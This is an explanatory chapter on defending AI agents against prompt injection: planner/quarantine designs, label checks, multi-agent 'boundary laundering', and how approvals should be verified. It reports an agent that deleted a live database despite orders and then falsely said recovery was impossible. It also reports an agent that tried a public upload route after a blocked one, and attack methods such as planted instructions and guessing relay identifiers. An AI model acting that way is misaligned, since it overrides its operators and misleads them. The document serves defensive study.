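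CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they aren't the references that Hardy had in mind. Suppose the owner asks the maintenance agent to tell the customer who reported the login fault when it began. The plan might be:

```
mail    = read_support_mail()
address = ask_reader("Who reported the login fault?", mail)
start   = read_logs("login fault, start time")
send_email(to=address, body=start)
```

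The privileged model wrote all four lines before the agent read any email, so no email can add a deployment. A hostile email can still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The tags show that the address came from a customer's email and that only engineers may read the body, so a policy that checks who may read the body denies the call.

That policy would also block the honest reply. The company could decide in advance that customers may learn when a fault started, and tag those times accordingly. A reply sent to a false address would then leak only the time the fault started.

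CaMeL makes some tasks harder because the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. The model also can't change its approach after reading something unexpected. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator divides professional tasks among four other agents. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points.

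### FIDES: hiding only the text that would lower trust

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, lets the planning model see more. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares each field's label with the label of the model's current input. It shows the model the fields that wouldn't make the input less trusted and replaces the others with variable names. The model might see an email's date but only a name such as "body 3" for its text. It can pass that variable to another tool without reading the text.

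Sometimes the next action depends on what the hidden text contains. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any of three emails asks for a meeting. FIDES can handle it in these steps:

1. The planning model fetches the emails, and FIDES stores their text in variables.
2. The planning model has an isolated model answer whether there is a meeting request, and the answer can only be yes or no.
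3. The planning model reads that answer.
4. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The answer is still labeled untrusted, but FIDES adds the answer's type to the label. A yes-or-no answer can carry one bit of information, a choice from a list can carry a little more, and free text can carry any amount. A policy can therefore allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would block untrusted free text.

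Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o, now an old model. The table shows how many injections succeeded and what percentage of tasks each agent completed in runs without attacks.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
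| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text without checking labels left 21 successful attacks, because the model could still open a variable and continue. Label checks stopped every attack but sharply reduced the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed. With checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher on average than the ordinary agent's, and 16 points higher when both used OpenAI's o1.

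The zeros exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, the attacker succeeded three times against FIDES with checks. The labels were also unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't label its data this way because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

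Some of the lost tasks could never pass, such as several banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Another task asked the agent to change a password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent could see the amounts but not the untrusted descriptions. It decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password. This was a poor decision, but it did not break the policy because only trusted data had influenced it.

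### What later work has broken and repaired

Separating the two models stops outsiders from adding actions, but they can still change the values those actions use. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes this. In an agent with two models and no tags, an injection cannot add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the agent already planned to send. Tags on the reply let a monitor catch this.

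Tags can miss leaks when a plan branches on private data. If a plan sends one message when a private value is 1 and another when it is 0, anyone who sees the message learns the value, even though neither message contains it. Costa and colleagues leave such leaks outside FIDES's guarantee because blocking them would rule out too much ordinary work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that an attacker can leak data efficiently through control flow, especially in programs where data can also act as instructions.

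Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more practical failure when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted request to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator and the agent that read the database both followed their plans. But the orchestrator included the summary in its message to a third agent, which handled messaging. That agent's privileged model treated the whole message as an instruction from its user and added an email to the outsider to its plan.

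They call this boundary laundering. The untrusted label disappeared when one agent's data became another agent's request. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool is vulnerable to it, even if each agent is secure alone.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two channels. The instruction channel accepts nothing that depends on a tool's output. The second channel carries everything else as named variables with their tags attached, and the receiving agent's privileged model can't read them. Over 949 attack trials per model, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% with no CaMeL to 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the second channel lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. They ran these tests without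 policies on data, so the results show only how well a fixed plan resists attacks.

The triage agent also needs to keep instructions separate from untrusted text. It can send "new fault report" as the instruction and the customer's words as a variable. If it combines them in one paragraph, the maintenance agent will label the text incorrectly from the start.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the plan runs. Their system turns the plan into a map of every path it could take and tests each path against rules, such as a ban on sending messages to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. Rules can also require steps to happen in a certain order, such as confirming an alert before disconnecting a computer. If a path breaks a rule, the system describes that path to the privileged model, which can rewrite the plan before the agent calls any tools. The map includes some paths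 through loops that can't actually happen, so the system sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### Simpler designs

A small team may not want to write an interpreter. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs that rest on one rule: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The two-model split and CaMeL's written program are two of them. The other four need less machinery:

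- Choose from a menu. The model translates a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results. A support bot could fetch a link to an order this way.
- Fix the plan before reading. The model lists its tool calls first, and the harness refuses any others. If the plan is to read the calendar and email the schedule to a named manager, a hostile calendar entry can change the email's text but not its recipient.
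- Read each document separately. One isolated model per file answers whether it is an invoice, and ordinary code collects the answers. A hostile file can misrepresent only itself.
- Remove the request after use. A customer's message becomes a database query, and the harness deletes the message before the model writes its answer. The customer can't then talk the model into a discount.

The same rule allows a design that is very easy to implement: the harness removes the tools for deployment and outside email as soon as the agent opens the mailbox. This suits sessions where the agent can finish using those tools before it reads any email. The restriction has to last as long as the agent has access to the email text, including in memory files and summaries. Otherwise, the agent could act on its notes from the email in a later session, when it has the tools again.

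Limiting an agent to the tools its task needs is a weaker defense. In Costa and colleagues' tests, a model that discarded unneeded tools at the start reduced successful injections from 152 to 20. The remaining attacks could use tools the task needed.

An even rougher method counts an agent's capabilities. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outside. Meta's Rule of Two lets an agent have any two without human approval. The maintenance agent has all three. Removing its email tool would leave it with two, but a customer could still influence a deployment. For this agent, the ability to change production should therefore count the same way as outside communication.

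### Runs that begin with untrusted text

In a chat, the model can plan from the owner's request before it reads anything else, but a webhook run may start with a stranger's commit message already in the model's input. If the harness drops permissions once the model has read untrusted text, it has to drop them before the first tool call in such a run, and the agent can then do little except investigate and write a draft.

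The plan therefore has to exist before the event arrives. The owner can have it written when saving the standing instruction, check it once and store it where the agent can't edit it. For a failed build, the stored plan could be:

1. The harness checks the webhook's secret and takes the build number from a field that the build system generated.
2. It gives the build log and commit message to an isolated reader with no tools.
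3. The reader answers with one of three words: code, dependency or infrastructure.
4. For "infrastructure", the harness sends the owner a fixed notice. For the other two, it starts a coding model in a sandbox with a copy of the repository, no credentials and no network.
5. The harness treats the finished patch as untrusted data and opens a pull request in one named repository, with no secrets in the build.

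Limiting the answer to one of three words follows an example in *L3M* (2026), where an isolated reader checks bug reports that anyone can write. Each answer gives the report's author at most log<sub>2</sub> 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence over the acting agent, provided timing and errors reveal nothing more. This limit no longer applies if the acting agent also opens the report.

The patch in step 5 can contain anything, so the fixed plan relies on the colleague who reviews the patch. An outsider can still influence which branch the plan takes, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. Every branch has to be one the owner would let an outsider choose, so none should contain a deployment.

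A yes or no from untrusted text is enough to do harm if it decides whether to deploy. Costa and colleagues accept such answers because they are too short to carry an instruction. That reasoning works for a calendar entry, but an attacker can trigger a wrong deployment decision with the yes or no alone. Rajani and colleagues' example of a protected value that becomes 41 or 42 has the same problem.

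The nightly job can deploy under a fixed plan if the harness checks the conditions in the owner's grant using only trusted values. An isolated reader takes the logs and writes the morning summary, so text planted in the logs can spoil the summary but can't affect the release.

Teams can check their existing workflows for missing limits. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) presents TaintAWI, a tool that traces text an outsider controls, such as an issue title, through a workflow file into an agent's prompt. It also treats the agent's output as tainted and follows it into later scripts. Then it checks the workflow's triggers, conditions and permissions to see whether an outsider could reach that path.

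### How often injections succeed now

Attack success rates vary widely between models. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed set of attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They caution that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark. In large-scale testing, attacks adapted to each target have succeeded against every frontier model tested.

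The lowest attack success rates for products come from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios 10 times each on the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were public on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data.

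| Product and mode | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

In auto mode, a second model reviews Claude's actions, but Claude resisted almost as well without that review. Most of the difference between the two companies' results therefore comes from the models themselves.

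The results in the table have several limitations. Anthropic paid for the test and published the results, though Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from it. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the table, whereas a real attacker can tune them on the current model. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, so the Codex figure may be out of date.

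Running one scenario ten times provides less information than testing ten different attacks. With no successes in 72 scenarios, the usual 95% upper bound on the success rate across similar scenarios is still about 4%.

In late August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on that mode. Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026), a company blog post, reports that researchers at Concordia University ran 4,176 experiments on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, and that 66.5% of malicious issues got past every guardrail.

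### Whether trained resistance is enough

After Anthropic published its results, someone involved in the announcement suggested on Twitter that "defeating the lethal trifecta" would have been a better title. Willison replied that he would love to believe it.

There is a reasonable case for relying on training. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so CaMeL had nothing to prevent there. On AssetOpsBench, the strongest models completed noticeably less of their work with CaMeL. Training can also help against attacks that labels don't stop. If an email persuades an isolated reader to write a misleading summary, every label may still be correct, and only a model that resists the email will get the summary right.

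But a low rate per attempt gives less protection when attempts are free. If each one succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each email had an independent 0.09% chance of success, an attacker who sent a thousand would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists an email once will often resist it again. An attacker can also change the wording after each failure, which a fixed benchmark doesn't do.

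Training on more attacks doesn't always help either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which it left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may repeat the same attack many times.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They point to image recognition, where researchers have worked on deliberately misleading inputs for over a decade without solving the problem. Anthropic also acknowledges that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

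Enforced limits also have weak points, including wrong labels, untrusted messages passed on as trusted, and plans that include a harmful branch. A reviewer can find these by reading code and settings, but nobody can yet show from a model's weights that the next injection will fail. The evidence therefore favours enforcing limits on any action whose harm the company couldn't easily undo, and relying on training for the rest.

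The maintenance agent therefore needs a fixed plan or a label check before every deployment and every email that leaves the company. It can read logs and draft summaries without either, provided the results stay inside the company. The owner's request for an emailed summary needs very little enforcement, because the only recipient is the on-call engineer and the harness can lock that address before the agent opens the mailbox.

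## Deciding who can approve an action

The maintenance agent read a customer's email about payment timeouts and then proposed deploying build 512. The harness refused because the email could have influenced that choice. Build 512 may still contain the right fix, and the owner can override the refusal by approving the deployment. The harness therefore has to distinguish the owner's approval from any other message that contains "yes" or "approved".

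An approval lets the agent go ahead despite the untrusted text only if the approver has authority over the deployment and the agent itself is allowed to deploy. If an engineer who may not deploy asks for a release and the owner approves it, the agent acts in the owner's name. If the company has barred the agent from deploying, the agent still may not deploy after the owner approves, because an approval doesn't add permissions.

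### Five conditions for an approval

The harness should accept a message as an approval only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Authenticated sender: the harness has verified which person made the decision.
- Authority over this action: the company lets that person decide on this deployment.
- Exact description: the message identifies the action, its target and its content, such as one particular build.
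- Time limit: the approval expires soon after the person gives it.
- Protected path: the message reaches the harness by a route that the agent can't write to.

Authentication doesn't settle authority, though people often treat it as if it did. Surapani and colleagues point out that knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that the agent may act for a given person or task. The same is true of human senders. The harness can be certain that a message came from a contractor, but the contractor still can't approve a release. Similarly, an owner who logs in in the morning hasn't approved whatever the agent proposes that afternoon.

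*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides about writing software that runs agents, stresses the need for an exact description. Its rule is that an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state, never a goal. If a teacher approves "fix grades and notify everyone", the agent chooses the students, scores and recipients while it runs. The slides recommend that the agent first prepare a complete description of what it will do for the teacher to approve.

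UT Austin uses an incident from July 2025 to show what can happen otherwise. An AI agent on Replit, a platform for building software, was working for a company called SaaStr, and the user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. The agent still wiped records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies from the live database, then falsely claimed that nobody could restore them. The user's order existed only as text, and the agent's credentials still let it change the live database. Nobody saw the exact command before it ran, so nobody could refuse it.

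The protected path matters because a model can be wrong about what the owner said. If the harness relies only on the model to report approvals, injected text can mislead the model into reporting one that the owner never gave. An agent that runs on the owner's full credentials could also log in to the deployment system and approve its own request. Approving should therefore require something the agent doesn't have, such as a security key that the owner has to touch.

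### Four messages that look like approvals

Each of these messages could reach the maintenance agent shortly before a deployment. None of them meets all five conditions.

| Condition | Owner's "yes" in chat | Webhook reading "approved" | Passing test suite | Another agent's report that the owner agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated sender | Yes | A system only | A system only | The other agent only |
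| Authority over the deployment | Yes | None of its own | None | None |
| Exact description | No | Only if it names the build and target | Names the code, but no target | Only in the agent's words |
| Time limit | No | No | No | No |
| Protected path | Not if the model interprets it | Not if the agent can cause the event | Not if the agent can change the tests | No |

The owner's "yes" comes from the right person, but its meaning depends on a question the model wrote. Suppose the agent asks "Shall I release the fix?" when the latest build is 511, and build 512 finishes before the owner answers. The "yes" could then refer to either build. The harness can prevent this ambiguity by generating the question from the pending call and taking the answer from a button that bypasses the model. A typed order such as "deploy build 512 to production" is better than a bare "yes" because the owner wrote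 the description, and ordinary code can compare it with the call.

A webhook containing the word "approved" does not establish who approved what. The word may come from a field that an outsider can fill in, such as a pull request title. Even a genuine approval may be for something else. A colleague who approves a pull request has accepted a code change, but may have no authority over when the company releases it.

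Unlike the owner's "yes", a passing test suite identifies the code precisely, but it shows only that the code did what the tests check. The maintenance agent can also open pull requests that change the tests, so the harness should count a result only if a colleague has reviewed both the tests and the code.

The other agent's report fails most of the conditions. The agent's credential proves who sent the report, but the agent's own claim is the only evidence of whether the owner agreed and to what.

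### Whether an automated message can approve anything

There is a good case that no automated message should count as approval. A webhook fires when something changes in another system, which doesn't mean that anyone decided to approve the action. Its secret authenticates only that system, so anyone who steals the secret, or whose text the system forwards, can write "approved". Someone could also capture a genuine approval and resend it later. After a bad release, a team that accepts such messages may find that every system reported an approval nobody remembers giving.

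Every remote approval reaches the harness as a message from software. When the owner taps a button on a phone, a server sends the harness an HTTP request, so a rule that rejects all automated messages would also reject the owner's approval. The harness needs to check whether a person with authority approved this action and whether the message proves it.

A deployment system can provide that proof. Suppose the owner logs in to it, looks at the changes in build 512 and approves the release with a security key. The system then signs a message containing the owner's account ID, the build, the target and the time. This approval is stronger evidence than a "yes" in chat because the owner was looking at the release itself. The signature has to cover all of those fields, since a secret that only identifies the caller doesn't stop someone from changing the contents. The harness is safer still if it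 treats the message as a notice and fetches the decision directly from the deployment system, because the lookup after a forged notice would find no approval.

An automated message can also meet a condition that a person set in advance, as in the owner's grant for nightly deployments. A policy engine, software that checks requests against written rules, can confirm at 2 a.m. that the tests passed and that a colleague reviewed every change. The owner made the decision when saving the grant, and the engine only reports that the conditions hold.

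The two sides can agree on most cases if they separate three things:

- Evidence that a condition holds, such as a test result. A machine can produce it, and it expresses no wish of the owner's.
- Proof of a human decision, such as the signed message from the deployment system. A machine can deliver it, but a person has to have decided.
- Consent, which is the owner's decision to allow this action. No message can create it.

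A thief who uses the owner's account and security key can produce proof of approval that looks perfect, even though the owner never consented. If the owner agrees only in a corridor conversation, the harness still has to wait, because it has no proof of that consent. A time limit and a short list of approvers reduce the damage from a false proof but cannot prevent one.

An automated message can carry a person's approval or satisfy a pre-authorisation, but it can't authorise an action that nobody decided to allow. A verified "passed" from the build-system webhook is therefore evidence, but the agent can't treat the word "approved" as an approval until the harness has found the person's decision.

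UT Austin's slides take a stricter line on pre-authorisation. They sort an agent's actions by consequence and give each level a default control:

| Level | Default control | In the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Automatic, with limited credentials | Reading logs |
| Local and reversible | Automatic, with a record of the changes and a clean-up | Editing a private copy of the code |
| Shared and reversible | Tell someone | Opening a draft pull request |
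| External and consequential | A person approves the exact action | Sending outside email, deploying |
| Irreversible or destructive | Two people, or an emergency procedure | Deleting live data, which this agent can't do |

Under that default, the owner would have to approve every nightly release. The owner's grant is a defensible exception if ordinary code can verify its conditions and the company can return to the previous version within minutes.

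### When a second model gives the answer

Some products hand part of the approval work to another model. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox that limits what it can reach. In Auto-review mode, when Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a separate Codex agent grades the request by considering the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI argues that this helps productivity, because people who run several agents at once can't have the work stop every few minutes while an agent waits for permission to fetch a web page.

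Letting a second model approve actions is reasonable for fetching web pages. A user who turns on Auto-review has pre-authorised the actions that model lets through, and most of them do little harm if it is wrong. But the model only estimates what the user would allow. Anthropic usefully distinguishes gaps in a plan that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. For example, an agent can look up whether build 512 passed its tests, but it has to ask the owner whether to release it an hour before a large customer's product launch.

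Models can also mistake signs of an approval for an approval. In *AI Agent Permissions*, a post on Waxell's company blog, Kelly quotes Anthropic on cases where the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode let a dangerous action through. The model "finds approval-shaped evidence and stops short of checking whether it's consent". Such evidence could be an old "go ahead" in the conversation or a document that describes the release as agreed. Kelly argues that an approval records an event and doesn't grant anything beyond it. For the maintenance agent, a second model can usefully refuse a deployment that the owner has approved, for example because the target looks wrong, but it shouldn't be able to give approval in the owner's place.

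### How Claude Code relays a permission prompt

Claude Code can send a permission prompt to the user's phone through a channel, the kind of small server that also brings outside messages into a session. Anthropic calls this permission relay. It works in these steps:

1. Claude proposes a tool call that needs approval. Claude Code holds the call and opens a dialog in the terminal.
2. Claude Code generates an identifier of five lowercase letters. It sends this to the channel server with the tool's name, a description of the call and a preview of the arguments.
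3. The channel server forwards the prompt to the user's chat app.
4. The user replies "yes" or "no", followed by the identifier.
5. The channel server checks the sender against its list, recognises the format and sends Claude Code a verdict of "allow" or "deny" with the identifier.
6. Claude Code looks for an open request with that identifier. If it finds one, it runs or rejects the held call and closes the dialog.

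The verdict goes from the channel server to Claude Code and never enters the model's input. Text that misleads the model can therefore cause a request but can't supply the verdict. Each verdict applies to only one call. Claude Code doesn't relay questions about whether to trust a project or connect a new MCP server, so the user has to answer those at the terminal.

If the user replies "yes" or "approve it" without the identifier, the channel server passes the reply to Claude as ordinary chat and the dialog stays open. This is inconvenient, but it prevents a "yes" meant for one question from approving something else. It also keeps the model from deciding whether a vague reply was an approval. If the identifier is wrong, Claude Code silently ignores the verdict.

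The identifier uses the alphabet without the letter l, which people can misread as a 1 or a capital I on a phone. That leaves 25 letters in each of five places, so the number of possible identifiers is

25<sup>5</sup> = 9,765,625

A single guess has about one chance in ten million of matching an open request, but a program can guess repeatedly. If a channel let strangers' messages through and nothing limited wrong guesses, a program that tried 100 different identifiers a second would make 2.88 million guesses in eight hours. That would give it a 29% chance of approving a request left open overnight.

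The prompt displays the identifier, so anyone who can read the chat, including every member of a group chat, can use it without guessing. The identifier links a reply to a request, but the sender check has to establish who replied. Anthropic therefore tells developers to offer permission relay only on channels that authenticate senders, since anyone who can reply through the channel can approve tool calls.

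In Anthropic's sample code, the sender check uses one list to determine both who may talk to Claude and who may approve its actions. That works when a developer is the agent's only user. But if the maintenance agent's owner added a support colleague to the list so they could report faults, that colleague could also approve a deployment. The channel server should keep a separate, shorter list of approvers, and for some tools it should accept approval only from the owner.

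The sample code does not verify the sender's name, so a program that the agent started on the same machine could also answer the agent's own request.

#### What the approver gets to see

Claude Code shortens the preview of the arguments to 200 characters. When Claude writes a file, the preview contains the path and the beginning of the content, so the user could approve a thousand-line file after seeing only its first few lines. The channel server may also omit the preview, leaving the user with only the description. For a shell command, Claude usually writes that description. If injected text has misled Claude about what the command is for, the description may be misleading too.

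The approval still applies to the exact call, since Claude Code runs the call it has been holding, but the user may have agreed to details they never saw. The maintenance agent's owner could avoid this with a deployment tool that takes only a product, a build number, a target and the package's digest. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from data, and any change to the data changes it. A call with those four values takes about 130 characters, so it fits in the preview, while a deployment script of several hundred characters would not.

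Anthropic's description of the relay doesn't include a time limit, so a request from 6 p.m. could still be open at 9 a.m. the next day, when a colleague may have released something else. People can answer from either the phone or the terminal, and Claude Code applies whichever answer arrives first. If someone at the terminal approves a call, the approval stands even if the owner refuses it by phone a moment later.

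### When another agent says the owner agreed

Suppose the triage agent sends the maintenance agent the message "The owner has approved build 512." The message may be true. But the triage agent may have taken the claim from a customer's email, or the owner may have written "fine, once support has confirmed the fault" and the triage agent left out the condition. The message is the same in each case, so the maintenance agent cannot tell from it which one occurred.

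Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have, says that Claude should treat tool results, documents and whatever the agents it directs send back as information, not as instructions from a principal. It defines Claude's principals as Anthropic, the operators who build on Anthropic's models, and users. If text in the user's turn claims to come from the operator and nothing verifies the claim, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's level of trust.

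Under these rules, the triage agent's message is a report that an approval exists. Claude can follow up on the report by looking for the approval or asking the owner, but can't deploy based on it. The triage agent isn't allowed to deploy, so it can't approve a deployment, even by passing on the owner's name.

The rules are weaker when a message comes from an agent that directs the recipient, because the directing agent counts as the recipient's operator or user. If the company put an orchestrator in charge of the maintenance agent, the orchestrator's claim that the owner had agreed would count as a principal's own words, even if the orchestrator had no right to deploy. Anthropic accepts that roles can be unclear in systems with several agents, and it expected to add more detailed guidance for them. It also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. The harness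 should therefore require the same proof whether the report comes from an orchestrator or from the triage agent.

Under the constitution, Claude can be less wary of an unverified message if following it would make Claude more cautious, so a relayed refusal needs less scrutiny than a relayed approval. If the triage agent reports that the owner wants no release today, the maintenance agent can wait and ask the owner. An outsider could abuse this to delay a release, but the owner can correct that with one message.

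Agents can still help deliver approvals. The triage agent could pass on the reference number of an approval record in the deployment system, which the maintenance agent's harness could then look up. Alternatively, the triage agent could carry a signed copy of the approval, which it can't alter without invalidating the signature. In both designs, the harness gets the owner's full decision, including any condition that a summary might have left out.

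### An approval record for build 512

For the deployment that the harness refused, a complete approval record could look like this:

```
action:         deploy
product:        main product
target:         production
build:          512
package digest: 4be1...c07a
replaces:       build 509
conditions:     tests passed; colleague reviewed every change
task:           release a fix from today's support mail
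requested by:   maintenance agent, session 2217
requested for:  the owner, user ID 1042
influenced by:  support email 8831; log search 8832
approved by:    user ID 1042, with a security key
issued:         7 October 2026, 14:05 UTC
expires:        7 October 2026, 14:20 UTC
one-use code:   7d90...e1b3
```

Before the harness asks the owner for approval, it writes every line up to "influenced by" and shows them all to the owner. It asks because a customer's email may have prompted the proposal, and the owner can see this in the lines. They also cover what Surapani and colleagues use to describe any tool call: the chain of principals, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of where the content came from.

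The remaining lines follow UT Austin's design, which stores a digest of the whole description alongside the approver's identity, a 15-minute limit and a single-use random code. A single digest is enough to detect a change to any line the owner saw.

Immediately before the deployment, ordinary code checks the following:

1. The description of the call that is about to run has the digest the owner approved.
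2. The approval hasn't expired.
3. Nobody has used the one-use code. The code is spent from this moment, even if the deployment then fails.
4. The approver still has the authority to approve this deployment.
5. The package, the version running in production, the test results and the reviews are still as the record describes them.

The deployment service is the best place for these checks, because the agent can't reach production without it. Checking only when the owner clicks "approve" isn't enough, since something may change in the minutes before the release.

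| What happens after 14:05 | What the check finds | Is the approval still valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a commit, and the build system rebuilds the package as build 512 | The package digest has changed | No |
| The agent sends the same package to a second production environment | The target has changed | No |
| The agent starts the deployment at 14:21 | The time limit has passed | No |
| The agent deploys at 14:08 and tries to repeat it at 14:12 | The one-use code is spent | No |
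| A colleague deploys build 510 at 14:10 | Production no longer runs build 509 | No |
| The owner loses the right to deploy at 14:11 | The approver has no authority | No |
| A contributor edits the title of a pull request | Nothing in the record has changed | Yes |

The record needs a digest as well as a build number because the original and rebuilt packages are both "build 512", and the owner looked at only one of them.

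Strict matching can make owners approve the same code twice. Some build systems put the current time into each package, so a rebuild of unchanged code gets a new digest and needs a new approval. A UT Austin exercise presents a similar problem, in which one score changes after somebody has approved publishing the grades of 120 students. If the approval covers the whole file, all 120 students have to wait. Students doing the exercise have to decide whether each extra field adds enough safety to justify the friction. For a deployment, the record should include anything that might have changed the owner's answer and leave out details such as titles and comments.

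When a check fails, the harness should stop, record what it found and request a new approval, with a description that shows the owner what changed. If a colleague's release of build 510 voided the old approval, the new request would list build 510 as the version to replace, and the owner could see whether the colleague had already fixed the timeouts.

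## Running the agent when nobody is present

If a check on the approval for build 512 fails at 2 p.m., the harness can ask the owner again, but at 2 a.m. nobody answers. According to UT Austin's slides, scheduled jobs have no one to ask, and a program has an approval step only if a developer builds one. The owner of the maintenance agent therefore has to decide in advance what the harness does when the nightly job reaches an action that needs approval. The owner has six main choices and can use different ones for different actions in the same job.

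| Choice | Main cost | Actions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call and continue | Any work that needed the call stays undone | Optional steps, and anything the owner never expected the job to do |
| Queue the action for a person | It waits until morning, and the facts may change | Outside email, and releases that fail a condition |
| Stop the run | One mistaken refusal can lose a night's work | Runs that look as if something has misled the agent |
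| Follow rules written in advance | Someone has to predict what the job will need | Routine actions with few possible arguments |
| Let a second model decide | It sometimes allows harm and sometimes blocks good work | Varied actions that the company can undo |
| Use a sandbox and don't ask | Anything that needs the outside world fails | Editing code and running tests |

### Refusing, waiting or stopping

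When the harness refuses a call, the agent may look for another way to get the same result. Anthropic describes a case in its own offices where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Claude Code blocked the attempt. The harness therefore has to block every route to a forbidden outcome, not just the command the owner thought of.

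Refusals are also easy to miss the next morning. Claude Code counts a scheduled task as successful if the session ended without a reported failure, even if Claude couldn't do the work. Anthropic tells users to read the transcript to find out what happened. The maintenance agent's harness could instead list every refused action at the top of the morning report, using its own records.

Queuing an action for approval keeps the decision with a person, which OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes as the default for actions that change data. At night the harness can hold one action while the rest of the run continues, or hold the whole run if later steps depend on the answer. The request may be out of date by morning, so the harness should check the facts again before asking for approval. An owner who finds forty requests in the queue may also be tempted to approve them all without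 reading them.

If Claude tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home directory, during a terminal session in auto mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval and shows a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers in time, it refuses the command and the session continues. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further commands of this type immediately.

Several refusals may mean that something has misled the agent, so it makes sense to stop the run at that point. Stopping after the first refusal would needlessly end many long runs if a model decides which calls to block. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000. If such errors were independent, a run with 500 harmless calls would have an 86% chance of at least one.

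### Rules and sandboxes

Writing a rule in advance takes the least effort when the action is predictable, but people who are tired of prompts write broad rules. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one rule that allowed shell commands. Many of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any program.

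A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a program can reach, so the agent can work inside it without asking for approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex treats the sandbox and the approval policy as separate layers, and its network access is off by default.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, show how many approval prompts a sandbox and automatic review can avoid. In their example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. A second model reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Trębacz and colleagues call the example illustrative because the ratios depend on the work and on how the company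 sets up the sandbox.

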